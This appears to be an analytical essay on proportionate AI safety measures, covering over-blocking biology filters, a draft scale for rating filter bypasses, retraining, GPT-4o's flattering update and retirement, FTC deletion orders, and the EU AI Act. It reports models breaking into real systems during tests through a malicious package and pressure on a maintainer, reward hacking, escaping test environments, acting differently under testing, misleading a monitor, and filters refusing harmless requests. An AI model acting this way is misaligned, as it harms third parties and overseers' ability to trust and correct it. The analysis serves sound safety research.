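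Anthropic gave its biology filter such a wide safety margin that it blocked almost everything. It judged that Fable could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere, and that harmful work is hard to tell from medicine. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. The company says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months, so the filter was the milder restriction. But in a reply to a critic, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei, who trained as a biologist, wrote that catching nearly all dangers means accepting many false positives, and that competitors advertise their looser filters to Anthropic's customers.

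On 7 August 2026 Anthropic changed its biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version cut diversions to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. A developer can easily get such a cut by moving the filter's boundary, but that lets through more dangerous requests as well as more harmless ones. Anthropic says it instead rewrote the rules that define what the filter should catch, asked experts to criticise them, produced new training data and retrained the filter. A filter that distinguishes requests more accurately can reduce false positives without missing more dangerous requests.

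It is harder to tell whether this one does. Anthropic said it had checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but that statement doesn't include a rate. Suppose the old filter diverted a million harmless requests, the new one diverts 150,000, and each needless diversion costs a user the equivalent of $1. The change then saves $850,000. If a dangerous request that gets through does $1 million of damage on average, one more miss would cancel the gain. If the average damage is $10,000, the new filter could miss 84 more and still be an improvement. The 85% figure measures only the reduction in burden, so it doesn't show whether the change was proportionate.

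Students, and patients asking about lab results, gained most from the change. Fable still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so most of the remaining burden falls on professional biologists. To relieve them, Anthropic has begun giving verified life scientists more permissive safeguards on some of its models, though not yet on Fable. As with any exemption that depends on proof, amateurs who have a good reason but no institution behind them may be left out.

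A false positive also does more harm in some subjects than in others. A programmer who gets an answer from a weaker model loses a little quality, but a person in crisis who mentions suicide and is flatly refused loses help that mattered. Anthropic counts such a refusal as a failure, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company now recommends that developers measure how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it helps with harmful ones. Some people object to the limits themselves, including a critic of Fable's restrictions on AI work, quoted in Fortune (2026), who argued that concentrating such capabilities "fundamentally slows scientific and technological progress".

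### Rating a bypass

When somebody finds a way round a filter, the developer has to decide how urgently to respond. During the June dispute there was no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale that it worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from 0 (no response needed) to 4 (critical), and each level should be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors rate a bypass by adding up its scores on four factors.

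| Factor | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | Even experts can do things they could not do with existing tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little skill or effort |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

This comes close to a measure of expected harm. Gain and breadth mostly concern the size of the harm, while ease and discoverability concern how likely it is. Assessors add the scores, whereas a calculation of expected harm would multiply, but Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit", and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them. If every point stands for a threefold increase, raising a bypass's breadth score by one point and lowering its discoverability score by one leaves its seriousness unchanged.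 The draft also sensibly assigns level 0 to any bypass that scores zero for gain, whatever its other scores, because an attacker who gains nothing can do no additional harm.

Anthropic illustrates gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. If a bypass had led a model to that flaw before any other tool could find it, the rating would have been high. The same bypass would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

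The bypass that led to the June order would also rate 0 by this test if Anthropic is right that weaker public models could do everything it unlocked. Officials worried that the next bypass might be worse could fairly reply that the scale rates one finding at a time, and that a string of trivial findings may still be evidence of a weak filter. The baseline can also move. If five companies release equally dangerous models in the same month, a bypass of any one of them adds little to what the other four already offer, so each might get a low rating even though the total danger has risen. Comparing a model with the available alternatives is therefore the right way to decide whether to restrict that model alone, but a poor way to decide whether to restrict all of them.

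The draft also omits the number of harmless users a response would affect, which a proportionality judgement must weigh against the benefit of responding. Two bypasses may both rate 3, while the repair for one diverts a thousand harmless requests a day and the repair for the other diverts ten million. Anthropic's repair in June made its filter flag more harmless coding, a drawback to weigh against fixing a bypass that the company considered minor. Anthropic wants to use the ratings to decide how to respond, and has promised immediate action on the most severe class, but a rating alone measures only the benefit of a response.

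The scale also doesn't record how sure the assessors are. A 2 based on an afternoon's work looks the same as a 2 based on a month of tests. Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they may never lower it. If each level represents a threefold difference in harm, scoring a level 1 bypass as a 3 overstates the harm ninefold, and assessors can't correct it. That caution might be defensible for a rating that triggers a few days of temporary measures. For longer measures, a range would be more useful, since a wide range is a reason to run more tests.

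### What retraining can fix, and what it can break

Unlike filters, retraining changes the model itself, so it can help where no filter is running or where the danger comes from the model's own conduct rather than from users' requests. In one simulated hacking exercise, testers gave Claude Mythos 5 and two successors, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, a task whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs, against 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. Anthropic thinks training explains part of the difference, but these are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. In a separate experiment, adding training designed to improve conduct reduced the kind of self-serving reasoning that accompanied the harmful acts.

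A developer tests whether retraining has worked by running such exercises again, but there are two reasons to be cautious about a good result. First, if a retrained model passes 150 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 2%, which would mean 20,000 failures in a million uses. Second, models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, so a retrained model may score well because it has learned to spot tests rather than to be careful. In the hacking exercise, the three models did severe harm only when their written reasoning treated the situation as fake, which it was. Anthropic admits that it therefore cannot be sure how far the results apply elsewhere.

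Retraining may also introduce new faults. A model may learn to obtain its training reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on an earlier Mythos model in February 2026 for this reason. The model had learned to pile up disclaimers because of a reward meant to encourage honesty. It had also begun to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one.

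The same post describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. In a simplified copy of a real attack, it carried out the whole attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did. The researchers chose these exercises for their flaws, and a careful developer would try to remove them. But badly designed training can make a model more dangerous outside the subject it was meant to improve, and demands for "more safety training" as a quick remedy should take this risk into account.

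### GPT-4o: going back, and ending

OpenAI had a milder case of the same problem in April 2025. On the 25th it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals holding flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It began restoring the previous version three days after the release.

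OpenAI could easily justify rolling back the flattering update. It needed to show only that the old version was probably better, not that the update had injured anyone. Hundreds of millions of people had already used the old version, and users lost only a few days' worth of improvements. Retraining the updated model instead would have taken longer and required another round of the kind of tests that had just proved inadequate. However, restoring an earlier version helps only when the fault is new, because it does not remove a danger that comes from an ability the earlier version also had.

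Retiring GPT-4o was much harder. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested. Some described the old model as a friend or said they relied on its manner. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was still several hundred thousand people, and users objected again.

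A more capable successor does not fully make up for the loss of GPT-4o to users who valued its particular character. Under the expected-harm standard, that loss has to be weighed against the cost of keeping an old model running and any harm it does. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to suicides. If those claims are right, the most attached users may include some of the people it endangered, and exempting them from the retirement would leave those people exposed to it. But OpenAI mainly gave low use as its reason, and a company that retires a product because few people want it does not have to prove that it is dangerous. It does owe the remaining users time to adjust. The two weeks' notice in 2026 was an improvement on August 2025, but it is short for someone who has talked to a model every day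 for a year.

### Deletion as an answer to wrongdoing

Regulators have mostly used the harshest measure in the table, deletion of the model, in response to alleged misconduct. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its use of facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app had allegedly collected from children without parental permission.

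Both orders were meant to stop a company from keeping what it gained by breaking the law, and neither depended on an estimate that the models would hurt anyone. The culpability standard therefore applies, with the developer as the offender. A later case mixes the two standards. In December 2023 the FTC settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, leading staff to follow or accuse them. The company had to delete the images and the algorithms derived from them, and could not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The five-year ban was meant to protect shoppers whom another careless system might misidentify.

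Deletion is an awkward penalty for large models because its severity depends on what the model cost to build and has little to do with how serious the offence was. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten million photos and had no right to 100,000 of them. Deleting the model also destroys the value of the other 9.9 million, and customers lose the model through no fault of their own. A fine can be matched more closely to the offence. Deletion is also seldom necessary to guard against an estimated danger, since keeping the weights offline prevents the same misuse and lets officials reverse their decision. The exception is a model so dangerous that the risk of someone stealing the weights outweighs any benefit it could ever have.

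### When no user has done anything wrong

Bans, filters and vetting are all designed to stop people with bad intentions, but in 2026 several models caused harm while carrying out tasks that their own testers had set. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of break-ins. On 30 July it reported that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and it later found a fourth incident.

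In the exercises, a model had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but because of a setup mistake they did. Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the public site from which most programmers install Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target.

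Anthropic first described these as something close to operational failures, because its models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. If the setup was the only fault, closing the connection is enough. But by September Anthropic had changed its view. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer evidence that the targets were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that its reasoning had been biased towards finishing the task and that it had acted recklessly, though it had not tried to hide anything.

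A separate test by the British government's AI Security Institute supports that conclusion. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, against 0 to 13% for three other models.

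Nobody had asked for any of this, so there was no misuser to ban. But the companies were partly to blame. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the correct setup of the test environment. This resembles the careless storage of a dangerous object, which Ashworth was prepared to treat as an offence.

Anthropic paused the tests, moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation, and added a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to state which targets are in scope and to check that every exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the exercise. It also wants prompts to include an instruction not to use the internet, rather than just a statement that there is no access. These steps burden a few dozen testers and hardly any users, so they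 would be proportionate under almost any estimate of the danger.

Deciding what to do about Mythos 5 was harder. Selected partners kept using it without the cybersecurity filters, which would block their defensive work. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing safety practices for them. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, and its 82% figure comes from an exercise designed to provoke harmful acts. But if Mythos 5.1 does the partners' work equally well, moving them to it would have few drawbacks and would probably remove more than half the risk. The necessity step would then count against leaving them with the older model.

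### How well the tests would reveal a higher risk

A mild measure makes sense if the developer would notice when it was not enough. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the expected harm from its models' known misalignment, meaning conduct that goes against their makers' intentions, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

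Doubt about whether the tests would catch a fault makes a reassuring result much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch the fault 90% of the time, finding nothing cuts the chance to about 1%. If they would catch it half the time, the chance is still about 5%, and if they would catch it only 10% of the time, it is about 9%. Anthropic's own experiments give some reason for concern. One of its monitors, which reviews a model's work afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. When researchers removed that reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half.

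Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it removed nothing. A separate METR investigation, which Anthropic had agreed to by 9 September, covers the incidents themselves, with much wider access to records and staff. Jurkovic and colleagues think the risk is low because of what the model cannot do. That has to be established again for every more capable model, so a decision not to limit one version is weak support for leaving the next one alone.

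### How much reduction is enough?

A developer can nearly always add another filter or another round of training, so it needs a rule for when to stop. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act told the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argue that nobody can follow such a rule, citing evidence from medical devices. After the Commission insisted in 2010 that device makers must reduce risks without regard to cost, the bodies that certify devices complained that they could not tell where reduction should end. Some consultants advised companies to keep weighing costs but conceal the calculation in a separate document.

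Some critics of requiring risk to be reduced "as far as possible" prefer the reasonableness standard that courts use for negligence. A court considers how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour would save lives, but it would make driving nearly useless. An "as far as possible" rule would have required Anthropic to keep blocking nearly every biology question put to Fable, and would have ruled out the August change unless the new filter caught everything the old one did. A reasonableness test would allow the change if the extra danger was small compared with the benefit to patients and students.

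Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that a reasonableness standard leaves room for disagreement about values, and that a company applying it to its own product has an interest in finding that precautions cost too much. They propose that regulators give detailed guidance and that the people affected have a say. This is better than a rule that hides the value judgements, but it depends on regulators who know enough to notice a self-serving calculation.

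The final Act is a compromise. Article 9 requires makers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", but doesn't specify who should judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or by what test. The article covers only risks that design, development or adequate technical information can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate. General-purpose models like Fable come under a separate duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which has no similar wording.

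The assessment should also go beyond feasibility when the best available measure achieves little. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that a reasonable judge may reject a system whose maker has done everything possible, if the remaining danger is too great for the benefit. Suppose retraining cannot yet bring the failure rate in the hacking exercise below one in three. A developer that reached that rate would meet the technical standard but could still have no good case for letting the model work unsupervised with an internet connection.
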